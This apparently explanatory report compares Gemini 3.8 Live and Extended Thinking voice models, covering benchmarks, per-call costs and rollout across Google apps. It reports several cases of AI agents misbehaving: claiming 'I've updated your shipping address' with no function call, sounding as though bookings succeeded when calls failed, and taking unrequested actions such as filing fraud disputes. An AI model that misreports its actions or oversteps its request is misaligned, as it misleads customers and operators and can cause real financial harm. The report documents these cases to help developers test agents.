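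Response time affects the index only indirectly, mainly if people in the Arena dislike waiting. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) reported that faster models generally had higher Elo ratings. Google's newest models don't fit that pattern well. Gemini 4 Live is the fastest of the three, but its Elo in early December was 949, compared with 1,063 for Gemini 3.8 Live. One possible explanation is that people care about when they get the answer, so a quick first sound followed by a long wait doesn't help much. A shop could test this on its own calls by checking whether the time to the first sound or the time to the answer better predicts when callers hang up.

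## Judging task completion and user preference

Extended Thinking beat Gemini 3.8 Live on the Speech to Speech Index because of τ-Voice ("tau voice"), which tests whether a voice agent can complete a customer's request over the phone. Sierra, which sells AI customer service agents, developed the test. It has 278 tasks: 114 for a shop, 114 for a telecoms company and 50 for an airline.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated call in which the agent receives a company policy and tools for looking up and changing records. The language model GPT-4.1 writes the caller's lines, and a text-to-speech system reads them aloud. In the "Clean" condition, the caller has an American accent, speaks from a quiet room and is polite. In the "Realistic" condition, callers have various accents, and the software adds traffic noise, barking dogs and moments when the sound drops out.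 These callers also interrupt, cough, murmur "mm-hmm" and talk to other people in the room.

When the call ends, a program compares the company's database with the correct final state. If the customer wanted an exchange and the agent issued a refund, the task fails, even if the agent was polite. A language model also checks whether the agent gave the caller the required information.

### Exchanging a jigsaw puzzle

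In one retail task, a customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. Ray and colleagues show how a 2.5-generation Google model handled the call with street noise in the background.

| Seconds into the call | What the caller does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Is halfway through the first sentence | Says hello over the caller |
| 68 | Cuts in with "Jigsaw first" | Stops correctly, then says nothing for five seconds |
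| 82 | Tells someone else "Give me a moment" | Stops and answers "Sure, take your time" |
| 113 | Cuts in with "Yeah, that's it" | Keeps talking |
| 121 | Murmurs "mm-hmm" | Correctly carries on |

None of these mistakes counts against the agent directly. The task score depends on the database and what the agent told the caller. The researchers separately measure how the agent handled the conversation, so an agent can pass the task even if a real customer would have abandoned the call. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated caller is more patient than a real one and has a perfect memory.

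The tools in the τ-Voice test also return results instantly, so the 3.8 models' ability to keep talking during a slow lookup barely affects their scores.

### Extended Thinking's 68.6%

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of τ-Voice. The voice scores below come from its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* in mid-November. The two text scores come from Ray and colleagues, who gave text models the same tasks in writing.

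| Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (text, with reasoning) | 85% |
| Phonic 1 (high) | 79.9% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 74.5% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% |
| Extended Thinking (high) | 68.6% |
| GPT-Live-1 (Sol, low) | 59.3% |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 56.5% |
| GPT-4.1 (text, without reasoning) | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (high) | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% |

Extended Thinking completed more than twice as many tasks as Gemini 3.8 Live, and nearly twice as many as the March model at its high level. Those gaps are far too large to be chance. The three-point gap between Extended Thinking and Grok Voice 3.0 could be due to chance, because a single run of 278 tasks has a margin of error of about six points either way, and repeating the same tasks three times narrows it only somewhat.

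Comparing scores from different testers is riskier. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* reports that the best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, when SpaceXAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 set the record. Artificial Analysis gives what is apparently the same model 52.1%. That 15-point difference between two runs of one benchmark exceeds most of the gaps in the table. Extended Thinking's 68.6% therefore does not show that it beat the April record, and the gap between its score and GPT-5's 85% is only a rough guide to how much scores fall when moving from text to speech.

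The newer τ-Voice 2.0 has 50 tasks in each of the three areas and uses GPT-5.5 as the caller. Artificial Analysis now discards and reruns calls in which the simulated caller contradicts its own instructions. OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 models receive extra instructions to pass reasoning and function calls to a more capable model, while every other model gets only the shared prompt. Customers may use GPT-Live-1 this way, but a developer comparing it with Google's models should prompt both with equal care.

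### Why the banking version is harder

Wheatley reported a score of 35.1% for Extended Thinking on the banking version of τ-Voice. In this version, the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents on accounts, credit cards and internal procedures, whereas the original gives it the policy directly.

Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* puts the whole collection at about 195,000 tokens. Both 3.8 models take in about 128,000, so neither could read all of it at once. The average task requires information from 18.6 documents and 9.5 function calls.

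In one example, a customer disputes a transaction and asks for a higher credit limit. The policies for the two requests affect each other, so the agent has to handle the requests in the right order. It also has to find procedures that appear only in the documents, and later reject a customer claim that contradicts the bank's policy. A mistake at any step leaves the database in the wrong state.

Better search alone wouldn't solve this. When Sierra gave text models the right documents in March, the best still completed only about 40% of the tasks. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents had trouble reasoning about complicated policies as well as finding them. Sierra also describes models that did what the customer asked and then took an extra "helpful" action, such as filing a fraud dispute along with an order for a replacement card. A model that does this fails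 the task, and in a real bank the extra action could freeze someone's money.

Artificial Analysis runs 97 banking tasks once each, and Extended Thinking's score of 35.1% means it completed 34 of them. With so few tasks, the 95% range is roughly 26% to 45%. The best text model in Sierra's post, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 37.4% on the first try with similar search tools. Extended Thinking was about level with this strong text model, which suggests that most of the difficulty is in the banking work, not the speech. Newer text models may score higher. At Extended Thinking's score, about two in three such calls to a bank would end with the wrong result.

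### Succeeding three times in a row

A business needs an agent that works every time. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the chance of three successes in a row would be the single-attempt score cubed:

- τ-Voice: 0.686³ = 0.32, or 32%
- Banking: 0.351³ = 0.04, or 4%

These figures are right for three different customers with randomly chosen problems. They are usually too low for three attempts at the same problem, because some tasks are easier than others. The table shows three hypothetical agents that each complete 68.6% of tasks on average.

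| How the agent's successes are spread | One attempt | Three out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 68.6% chance | 68.6% | 32% |
| Half the tasks have a 95% chance and half have 42.2% | 68.6% | 47% |
| The agent always completes 68.6% of tasks and never completes the others | 68.6% | 68.6% |

Sierra's banking results show how large the effect can be. GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of tasks on one attempt. If attempts were independent, it would have succeeded on all four attempts for about 2% of tasks, but it did so for 20.6%. The model could do about a fifth of the tasks fairly dependably and failed most of the rest at least once.

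A shop can plan around that pattern. If the agent reliably handles address changes but often fails at exchanges with a price difference, the shop can send those exchanges to its staff. An agent with a 68.6% chance of success on every call would be much harder to use, because the shop couldn't tell in advance which calls its staff should take.

### EVA-Bench and the Pareto frontier

*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test from the business software company ServiceNow, scores task completion and conversation quality separately. The scores are called EVA-A, for accuracy, and EVA-X, for experience. In each of the 213 scenarios, one program phones another. If the simulated caller makes a mistake, the software detects it and generates the conversation again before scoring.

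On a single attempt, none of the 12 systems in the paper scored above 0.5 on both measures. Performance was also unreliable across repeated attempts. For the typical system, the share of scenarios it got right at least once was 0.44 higher than the share it got right every time.

With two scores, there may be no single winner. Suppose four agents get these results:

| Agent | Accuracy | Experience |
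|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Agent C is worse than B on both measures, so there is no reason to choose it. A is the most accurate, B is the most pleasant, and D is more accurate than B and more pleasant than A. These three form the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option matches or beats on every measure. Adding D moves the frontier outward, even though D isn't the best on either measure.

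Google says that its new models push this frontier on EVA-Bench, while Wheatley reported that Gemini 3.8 Live ranked first. These are different claims, since D in the example supports the first but not the second. ServiceNow published the paper in May, four months before Google released the models, so it can't confirm either claim. Google's wording is safer to repeat. Before relying on the first-place ranking, a reader would need to know whether it refers to accuracy, experience or some combination, and whether it holds over repeated attempts.

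### What people prefer in the Speech Agent Arena

In the Speech Agent Arena, people hold live conversations with two unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. In an example from Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview*, a paid participant plays a new dental patient who wants an appointment on Tuesday at 9:30, or the earliest free morning if that time is taken. The participant calls one model, then makes the same request to the other. Each model plays the receptionist and has functions for finding the patient's record, checking free times and booking an appointment.

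The Arena has 35 scenarios. In 15 of them, the voice model must use a function call to complete a task, such as booking an appointment or ordering pizzas. The other 20 are conversations about topics such as a swimming pool's opening hours. For the 15 function-call scenarios, a language model reads the transcript and checks whether the participant stuck to the task. It then checks whether the voice model made the right final function call, with no unwanted extras.

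At launch, Gemini 3.8 Live ranked second in user preference, behind its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, at the minimal thinking level. The order was the same in mid-November.

| Model | Elo | Right final function call | Time to first audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (minimal) | 1,089 | 74.6% | 0.96 seconds |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 1,074 | 93.2% | 1.18 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (high) | 1,062 | 71.8% | 2.99 seconds |
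| Grok Voice 3.0 | 1,059 | 94.8% | 0.81 seconds |
| Extended Thinking (high) | 966 | 89.1% | 1.35 seconds |

A 15-point Elo lead means people would be expected to prefer the older model in about 52 of 100 comparisons. The lead is well inside the margin of error, which was about 30 points either way for most models in an earlier Artificial Analysis snapshot, with 650 to 800 samples each. The top four models in the table are best treated as tied.

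The more important difference is in the third column. The older model failed to make the right final call in about a quarter of eligible conversations, and Gemini 3.8 Live failed in about 7%. People liked the two models about equally, but the new one would have booked appointments for many more callers. Artificial Analysis found that in some conversations the model sounded as though it had completed the request when the final function call had failed. An Arena participant can easily miss this because they never try to use the booking.

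Speed probably matters less than the ranking suggests. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live took three times as long to start speaking at the high level as at the minimal one, yet people would still be expected to prefer the high version in about 46 of 100 comparisons between the two. Its better reasoning may have made up for some of the delay. The times in the table come from Big Bench Audio questions, so the pauses in Arena calls may have been shorter.

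Extended Thinking's low rating is harder to explain by speed. It started speaking almost as soon as Gemini 3.8 Live, but its Elo was 108 points lower, which means losing about 65 of 100 comparisons between the two. Fillers, progress reports or a longer wait for the real answer could be responsible, but Artificial Analysis doesn't test these separately. Its reviewers noticed that popular models tended to respond quickly, sound natural and produce few strange noises.

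Better reasoning also has little room to help on the Arena tasks, because Gemini 3.8 Live already made the right final call in 93.2% of them. It completed only 30.1% of τ-Voice tasks. An Arena task such as booking a dental appointment takes a few steps, while a τ-Voice customer may want two changes to an order, change their mind about one, and ask for something the policy forbids.

### Running a trial on real tasks

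No public test uses a particular shop's policies, products and customers, but a developer can use the best parts of these tests in a trial of a few dozen tasks.

1. Choose the tasks from recorded calls, in roughly the proportions in which customers bring them. Include some that the agent should refuse. A recording can't answer the agent's questions, so it works only for testing single turns. For whole conversations, turn each call into a card like the dental patient's and have a person or a simulated caller act it out. Sierra has released the τ-Voice software, including its simulated caller, for anyone to adapt.

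2. Write down the correct final state of the database for each task before the first call. For an exchange, this means the right item on the right order, the new address, and no other changes. Restore the database to its starting state before every attempt. Don't use the agent's own account of what it did as evidence of success.

3. Run every task at least three times with each model. Report how many tasks the agent completed on an average attempt and how many it completed every time. Repeats reveal unreliable tasks but don't replace variety. With 50 tasks and a success rate of 80%, the margin of error is still about 11 points either way, so a gap of a few points between two models means little.

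4. Begin with clear speech, then add noise, accents and interruptions one at a time. In the τ-Voice paper, Google's 2.5 model completed 45% of retail tasks with clear speech. Noise lowered that to 40%, accents to 44% and interruptions and other turn-taking problems to 33%. A developer with those results should work on turn-taking first. The 3.8 models may have different weaknesses. Ray and colleagues used synthetic accents, so recordings of real customers or calls from real people are a better test.

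5. Test names, email addresses and order numbers separately. Google DeepMind says its live models handle such details reliably, but the agents in the τ-Voice paper often misheard names and emails even when callers spelled them out. That blocked the identity check and everything after it. Artificial Analysis has a strict test for this, called τ-Entity, in which the agent must record a detail correctly in all three of its audio conditions to get any credit.

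6. For every failure, find the first serious mistake and sort the calls by cause. Two people should do this independently. In the τ-Voice paper, two raters agreed on 76 of 91 failed calls before discussing the rest.

The table shows how those 91 failures divided. A new agent's failures may divide differently, because the researchers tested older voice models and chose tasks that text models or agents with clear audio could do.

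| First serious mistake | Failures | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reasoned badly or broke the policy | 29 | Clearer instructions, or a model that reasons more |
| The agent misheard something | 26 | Reading details back, or asking the caller to spell them |
| The agent made something up | 12 | Comparing its promises with the function call log |
| The agent stopped responding | 5 | Different turn-taking settings, or echo cancellation |
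| The call ran out of time | 5 | Shorter replies and fewer separate lookups |
| The simulated caller made the mistake | 14 | Correcting the caller and repeating the call |

The made-up statements need particular attention. In one simulation, an agent told the customer "I've updated your shipping address" without making any function call. The customer would have hung up satisfied, and the parcel would have gone to the old address. A satisfaction survey right after the call would not have revealed the error, so the trial should record callers' opinions of the conversation separately from whether the agent completed the task.

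## Choosing a model and estimating its cost

Google DeepMind recommends Gemini 3.8 Live for "keeping costs low", but Google charges the same price per token for both 3.8 models. Extended Thinking costs more only because it uses more tokens, mainly for reasoning. These are the pay-as-you-go prices from Google in October 2026:

| | Price per million tokens | Google's estimate per minute |
|---|---|---|
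| Text input | $0.75 | |
| Audio input | $3.00 | $0.005 |
| Image and video input | $1.00 | $0.002 |
| Text output, including thinking tokens | $4.50 | |
| Audio output | $12.00 | $0.018 |

At the end of November, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* listed the same rates for Gemini 3.8 Live.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live has had the same prices since March. In Google's price list from that month, the older 2.5 native audio model had the same audio prices, but its text output cost $2.00, so reasoning was less than half as expensive. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies Google's changelog, lists prices for the successor, Gemini 4 Live, that match those of 3.8.

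### A ten-minute support call

Suppose a support call lasts ten minutes and the model speaks for five of them. Audio uses 25 tokens a second, or 1,500 a minute. The microphone stays on throughout, so it is safest to budget for ten minutes of input:

- Input: 10 × 1,500 = 15,000 tokens, or 4.5 cents.
- Output: 5 × 1,500 = 7,500 tokens, or 9 cents.

That makes 13.5 cents, but the real bill may be several times higher. Google Cloud charges for the whole conversation so far on every turn, where a turn in its billing rules means one user input and the model's response. If a call has *n* turns of equal length and *T* audio tokens in total, then

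tokens billed again = *T*(*n* − 1) / 2.

With 20 turns, that is 22,500 × 19 / 2 = 213,750 tokens. These tokens cost 64 cents at the audio input price, nearly five times as much as the new audio. This assumes that Google keeps both sides of the conversation as audio and charges for the model's earlier speech as input.

The number of turns therefore matters as much as the length of the call. The same ten-minute call would add 30 cents with 10 turns and $1.32 with 40. An agent that asks for the name, postcode and order number one at a time costs more than one that asks for them together.

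Google offers a large discount on input its text models have processed before, but Google Cloud lists no such discount for Gemini 3.8 Live. Context window compression can reduce the extra charge in the 20-turn call from 64 cents to 29 if the window keeps only the last five turns, but the model then can't use anything older than two and a half minutes.

The Gemini API's pricing page gives per-minute estimates and doesn't mention this rule. A developer using that service should make a long test call, add up the token counts the server reports, and compare the total with the bill.

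The next table estimates the cost of the 20-turn call for each model. The estimates use no thinking tokens per reply for the March model at its minimal thinking level, 100 for Gemini 3.8 Live and 1,000 for Extended Thinking. These numbers are assumptions, because Google doesn't publish typical ones. Transcripts of both sides are counted at 175 text tokens per minute of speech, Google's estimate for its transcription models.

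| Cost in cents | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Gemini 3.8 Live | Extended Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New audio | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Transcripts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Thinking tokens | 0 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Total without earlier turns | 14.3 | 15.2 | 23.3 |
| Earlier turns | 64.1 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| Total | 78.4 | 79.3 | 87.4 |

Extended Thinking costs about 8 cents more than Gemini 3.8 Live on these assumptions. At 3,000 thinking tokens per reply, the difference would be 26 cents. Progress reports add 1.8 cents for each extra minute of speech, not including any charge for them on later turns. Written instructions are also charged on every turn, and 3,000 tokens of them would add 4.5 cents to the call with any of the models.

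### When the dearer model is cheaper

A cheap call that fails is poor value. Dividing the cost of a call by the success rate gives the cost of a completed task, as long as a failed attempt costs nothing more than another try. Usually it does cost more, because a person has to take over. If a call costs *c*, the model succeeds with probability *p*, and handing a failed call to a person costs *H*, the average cost is

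*c* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

The table uses the call costs above and an invented handover cost of $6. The success rates come from Artificial Analysis, with the Speech Agent Arena as a proxy for simple tasks and τ-Voice for harder ones.

| | Gemini 3.8 Live | Extended Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks completed | 93.2% | 89.1% |
| Model cost per completed task | $0.85 | $0.98 |
| Average cost with handovers | $1.20 | $1.53 |
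| Harder tasks completed | 30.1% | 68.6% |
| Model cost per completed task | $2.63 | $1.27 |
| Average cost with handovers | $4.99 | $2.76 |

On the harder tasks, Extended Thinking saves $2.23 a call. It costs 8 cents more per call, so it breaks even if it completes just 1.4 more calls in every hundred than Gemini 3.8 Live. That threshold is the same whether or not Google charges for earlier turns, because the charge is equal for both models. Even with 3,000 thinking tokens per reply, the threshold is 4.4 calls in a hundred.

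Most businesses get both simple and hard calls. With these figures, using Extended Thinking for every call becomes cheaper once about 13% of calls are hard. If the two models are equally good at simple tasks, which is possible given the Arena results, the threshold drops to 4%. A shop that can recognise hard calls early could send only those to Extended Thinking.

The formula assumes that someone notices each failure. One that nobody notices can cost far more than a handover.

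The same method gives the highest price worth paying for a rival model. On τ-Voice, OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 Astra completed 74.5% of tasks and SpaceXAI's Grok Voice 3.0 completed 71.6%. If a handover costs $6, their higher completion rates would save 35 and 18 cents per call, respectively, compared with Extended Thinking. Astra would therefore be the better buy at up to about $1.23 for the ten-minute call, and Grok at up to $1.05. If Google turns out not to charge for earlier turns, these limits fall to 59 and 41 cents.

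These limits favor the rivals, since neither lead over Extended Thinking is certain. The Astra figure should also include the price of the more capable model that does its difficult work.

### When a cascade is the better choice

A cascade rereads earlier turns as text, which is much cheaper. A minute of speech is 1,500 audio tokens but only about 175 text tokens, and each text token costs less. This is the same ten-minute call with Google's own models, again with 1,000 thinking tokens per reply:

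| Stage | Until 31 December 2026 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live | 7 cents | 7 cents |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9 cents | 18 cents |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS | 5 cents | 9 cents |
| Total | 21 cents | 34 cents |

The cost rises because Google's introductory prices for the text and speech models end. Even then, the cascade would cost well under half of Extended Thinking's 87 cents. If the service doesn't charge again for earlier turns, Extended Thinking costs 23 cents, and the cascade becomes more expensive in January.

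A cascade is therefore the better choice for long calls with many short turns and for calls where a business must check each sentence before the customer hears it. It needs its own trial, though, because the 3.8 models' success rates don't apply to it.

### Availability, limits and shutdowns

Both 3.8 models have been generally available on the Gemini API since launch, but only the cheaper one, Gemini 3.8 Live, is clearly generally available on Google Cloud. The *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announced its general availability on 24 September. They had no such entry for Extended Thinking by 23 November, and that model's name on Google Cloud still ends in "preview". A company that doesn't allow preview models in production would have to use Extended Thinking through the Gemini API or choose another model.

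Rate limits depend on the customer's account, so a developer should estimate the peak load before launch. For example, 100,000 two-minute calls a month, spread over ten hours a day, average 11 calls at once, but there could easily be several times that many on a Monday morning. According to Releasebot's copy of the changelog, paying customers get higher limits on Gemini 4 Live than on the 3.8 models.

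Google calls Gemini 3.1 Flash Live a "legacy preview model" and recommends moving to Gemini 3.8 Live. It gives no shutdown date, but it can shut down preview models quickly. It released the finished version of the text model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 7 May and shut down the preview on 25 May (Google, 2026). It had shut down two older Live API models in December 2025.

Google sometimes redirects requests for an older model to a newer one. Releasebot lists such a redirect for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1 December, with different prices and changes that can break existing code. If Google did the same with the March voice model, agents that rely on it to wait for function results could malfunction without warning. It is better to test the newer model first and then switch deliberately.

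Gemini 4 Live changes the choice for new projects because, according to the changelog, it handles both fast dialogue and background reasoning in one model. A developer can start at the minimal thinking level and raise it if the agent fails at harder tasks. The four recommendations below are for choosing between the 3.8 models, but they can also help a developer choose a starting thinking level for Gemini 4 Live.

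### Four applications

Gemini 3.8 Live is the better fit for appointment booking. It handled the Arena's short function-call tasks well, and people liked talking to it more than to Extended Thinking. It can also wait for the calendar to confirm a time before announcing it. A clinic whose patients often need several linked appointments should test both models on those calls. If each handover costs $6, Extended Thinking would need to complete 1.4 more calls in every hundred to make up for its higher price.

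Neither model should settle bank disputes alone. Extended Thinking completed 35.1% of the banking tasks, which would save about $1.24 per call (0.351 × $6 − $0.87) before counting mistakes. If an unnoticed mistake costs the bank $50, one in about 40 calls cancels that saving. Extended Thinking could collect the facts and leave the decision to staff. A bank that wants to automate more should first run repeated trials on its own disputes, to check that the agent gets them right consistently and makes no changes before handing over those it can't resolve. The trials should also include a cascade.

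A tutor that looks at a pupil's homework through a camera needs to reason well, so Extended Thinking is the natural first choice. It made far fewer errors than Gemini 3.8 Live on Big Bench Audio, but that test doesn't include images or conversations with pupils. If teachers mark both models' explanations of schoolwork and find no difference, people's preference for Gemini 3.8 Live's conversation would be a good reason to switch to it.

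Video input can cost more than reasoning. Google Cloud counts 258 tokens per image, so sending one frame a second costs 1.5 cents a minute, over seven times Google's estimate of 0.2 cents. In a ten-minute lesson with 20 turns, being charged again for earlier frames on every turn could add well over a dollar. Sending ten still images instead, only when the pupil has written something new, would cost about 3 cents, including the repeat charges.

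Gemini 3.8 Live is the better choice for a high-volume information line. A two-minute call with four turns costs about 5 cents, so 100,000 calls a month cost about $4,900. Extended Thinking would cost about $6,500 for the same calls, and its better reasoning adds little to simple answers such as opening hours.

The bill also depends on where the model gets its answers. The first 5,000 searches each month are free and Google charges $14 per thousand after that, so one search per call would add $1,330. Putting 1,000 tokens of opening hours and prices in the instructions instead would add about $300. The operator should review the calls that end with the caller asking for a person. If many of them involve comparing products or working out which rule applies, Extended Thinking could pay for itself on those calls.

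## Using the models in Gemini Live, Search Live and Workspace

Google, rather than the user, chooses which 3.8 model runs in each of its own apps. In September it put Extended Thinking into Gemini Live and the voice features of Gmail, Docs and Keep. It put Gemini 3.8 Live into Search Live, the voice mode of Google Search. In the table below, AI Plus, AI Pro and AI Ultra are Google's paid plans for individuals, from cheapest to most expensive. Business accounts belong to Google Workspace, the package of office apps that Google sells to companies and schools.

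| Feature | Model from 15 September | Who can use it | Countries and languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live | Extended Thinking | Anyone with the Gemini app | Over 150 countries and 45 languages, by Google's count in 2025 |
| Daily Brief in Gemini Live | Extended Thinking | AI Plus and above | United States at launch in August |
| Spark tasks in Gemini Live | Extended Thinking for the conversation | AI Pro and above | United States at launch in August |
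| Search Live | Gemini 3.8 Live | Anyone with the Google app | Over 200 countries and territories, many languages |
| Gmail Live | Extended Thinking | AI Plus and above; promised for business accounts | Worldwide, in English, on Android and iPhone |
| Docs Live | Extended Thinking | AI Pro and above; many business accounts since October | Worldwide, in English, on Android and iPhone |
| Keep Live | Extended Thinking | AI Plus and above; promised for business accounts | Worldwide, in English, on Android only |

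The second column is already going out of date because Google started moving Gemini Live and Search Live to Gemini 4 Live on 2 December. Gmail, Docs and Keep were not in that day's rollout, so their voice features probably still run on Extended Thinking.

Reports differ on which Google AI plans include Keep Live. Chrome Unboxed lists only AI Pro and Ultra. Google's announcement, *Use your voice to get more done in Gmail, Docs, and Keep* (Kim, 2026), also lists AI Plus, as does the corrected version of 9to5Google's *Google rolling out Gmail Live, Docs Live, and Keep Live* (2026).

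Businesses have waited longer than individuals. On 18 October, Begeek's *Google lance Gmail Live, Docs Live et Keep Live* (2026) still described all three features as limited to paid Google AI subscribers. Docs Live began reaching business accounts three days later, in English only, according to HelenTech's *Google ドキュメントの Docs Live、Workspace ユーザー向けに展開* (2026). Gangwar's *Google Docs on Android is getting a Gemini Live-like upgrade* (2026) lists the eligible plans as Business Standard and Plus, Enterprise Standard and Plus, Google AI Pro for Education, and the AI Expanded Access add-on. It does not list Business Starter, the cheapest business plan.

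Google has announced or is preparing three other changes:

- **Gmail Live and Keep Live for business accounts.** Google promised these in September as "coming soon". On 10 November, Google (2026) gave all adult Workspace users written summaries of long email threads and a tool for drafting emails from a short prompt. Gmail Live was not included.
- **Editing documents directly by voice.** Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), from the company's developer conference in May, promised this for some time after the launch of Docs Live.
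- **A more conversational Gemini Live for Google Home.** Diaz (2026), in *Got ideas?*, reported on 18 November that Google was preparing this for subscribers to its smart-home service.

### The August upgrade of Gemini Live

Google upgraded Gemini Live on 26 August, twenty days before it released the 3.8 models. Gemini 3.5 Live replaced Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, according to 何 (2026) in *Google Gemini Live 大幅升級*. Developers could try a version called Gemini 3.5 Live Experimental.

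The new model was supposed to cope better with pauses and interruptions. If a user breaks into a recipe with "Wait, I don't have any eggs", it should suggest a substitute and carry on with the same recipe. eWeek's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* reports that the March model, even with reasoning switched on, scored only 36.1% on Scale AI's Audio MultiChallenge, which includes the interruptions and hesitations of ordinary speech.

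Gemini 3.5 Live could also respond to what was on the screen during a conversation. In the Gemini app for Mac, a user could ask aloud for a summary of a file on the computer, reformat text while moving it from one app to another, or create an image at the cursor. A year earlier, Google's *Gemini Live* had introduced visual guidance, which lets the app highlight an object in the camera's view, such as the screwdriver to pick up from a row of them.

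People could also mix languages within a conversation. Google began rolling out a separate live translation option at about the same time, for two people who don't share a language. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini Live's latest upgrade makes talking across languages easier*, found it in the voice settings, just below the list of voices. In a hands-on test, the app detected spoken Hindi and showed English captions. Some phones got the redesigned settings before the translation option, so a user who couldn't find it may have had to wait.

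#### Doing things as well as talking

On the same day, Google gave Gemini Live more access to people's accounts. Joshi (2026), in *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live*, described four additions:

- Spark, Google's AI agent, can take on jobs with several steps in Docs, Sheets, Drive and on the web. It can work on a schedule for days or weeks, even while the app is closed.
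- Daily Brief gives a spoken summary of the day from Gmail and Calendar.
- Inbox management lets the user search, summarise, star, archive or delete emails.
- Personal Intelligence lets Gemini Live use past conversations and connected apps such as Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. A user can ask for the name of a restaurant from last summer's holiday.

Thurrott reported that Spark and Daily Brief were available in Gemini Live only in the United States. People have to connect their other apps in their Personal Intelligence settings to use the features that draw on those apps.

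Joshi justified the investment by saying that 63% of Gemini users talk to it out loud. That figure doesn't measure how often they do so, so someone who has dictated one question counts as much as someone who talks to the app every morning.

Oberoi (2026) writes in *Gemini Live is learning to walk the walk after talking the talk* that Gemini originally handled complicated written requests and Gemini Live held casual conversations. The August features began to blur that division. They also made mistakes more serious than a wrong answer in a chat, because a wrong action can remove an email or put a false date in a calendar.

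#### What Extended Thinking added

Gemini 3.5 Live powered the app for less than three weeks before Extended Thinking replaced it on 15 September. The new model reasons more and gives spoken progress reports while it works.

The difference should be small for a question like "When is my dentist appointment?", which takes one lookup. It should be larger for "Can I get a haircut between dropping off the kids and the dentist?", because the model has to find both appointments, allow for the drive and work out whether the gap is long enough. The model can probably do this, since it scored high on spoken reasoning puzzles, but it was tested at the high thinking level, and the app may use a lower one.

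The change may have made casual conversation worse, since people in the Speech Agent Arena rated Extended Thinking well below Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which the app used until August. The Arena tests the models through a developer interface, while the app has its own instructions and voices, so the gap could be different in the app. Still, people who mostly chat with Gemini Live had less to gain in September than those who use it to plan a week.

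The date of a Gemini Live review also matters, because Gemini Live ran on four models between March and December 2026. A review from July describes Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, one from 1 September describes Gemini 3.5 Live, and one from October describes Extended Thinking.

### How Search Live answers a question

Search Live is part of AI Mode, the section of Google Search that answers questions in a conversation. To use it, the user opens the Google app, taps the Live icon and speaks. The user can also turn on the camera and ask about whatever is in view.

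Suppose someone points the phone at a houseplant with brown spots and asks, "What's wrong with this, and is it dangerous for my cat?" The model needs both the picture and the question, because the question doesn't name the plant. Search Live then works in roughly these steps:

1. It identifies the plant, perhaps as a peace lily.
2. It splits the question into several searches and runs them at once, a technique that Google calls "query fan-out". One search might look for causes of brown spots on peace lilies, and another for their effects on cats.
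3. It combines the results into a spoken answer and shows links to web pages on the screen.
4. It keeps the conversation open, so the user can ask "How often should I water it?" without naming the plant again.

A mistake in the first step carries through to the rest. Peace lilies usually irritate a cat's mouth, while true lilies can destroy its kidneys. If Search Live mistakes a true lily for a peace lily, it will find accurate pages about the wrong plant, and the links will seem to support a falsely reassuring answer. The user can catch this by asking which plant it identified and comparing the plant with photos on a linked page. A vet is a better source for a question this serious.

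The links also matter for ordinary questions. A spoken answer combines information from several pages, so a listener can't tell whether a claim came from a veterinary college or a shop selling fertiliser. Users who are driving or cooking won't see the links, so it's safer for them to treat the answer as provisional.

#### From a US test to 200 countries

Google first tested Search Live in the United States in June 2025 and opened it to all English-speaking users there that September. Its early models included an updated Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, which Xu and Sainath introduced across Google's products in *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions*. In March 2026, Google moved Search Live to Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and expanded it to more than 200 countries and territories. The model's ability to handle many languages made this expansion easier because Google did not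 have to build a separate voice system for each language.

Search Live switched to Gemini 3.8 Live in September. Google probably chose it over Extended Thinking because Search Live has many users. The service is free and available almost worldwide, and Google DeepMind recommends Gemini 3.8 Live for high volumes of requests. Many spoken searches also need a quick fact more than long reasoning.

The new model scored much higher on Full Duplex Bench, so users should have noticed better turn-taking. If Search Live runs its searches as non-blocking function calls, it can also say "Let me look that up" during a search, when the March model would have stayed silent.

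Any gain in accuracy depends on how Google had set up the March model. Gemini 3.8 Live reasons far better than that model did at its minimal level, but not at its high level. A free service with so many users is unlikely to have used the slowest setting, so the answers are more likely than not to have improved. Accuracy depends at least as much on the search results, because even a model that reasons well will give an outdated answer if it relies on an outdated web page.

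### What voice can do in Gmail, Docs, Sheets, Drive and Keep

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that Google would bring conversational features to Gmail, Docs and Keep. Google began beta testing Gmail Live in June, according to Engadget's *Google rolls out AI-powered voice capabilities for Gmail, Docs and Keep*, and released all three features on 3 September. Extended Thinking came out twelve days later, so the earliest users tried the features with a different model.

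| App | What the user can ask for | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
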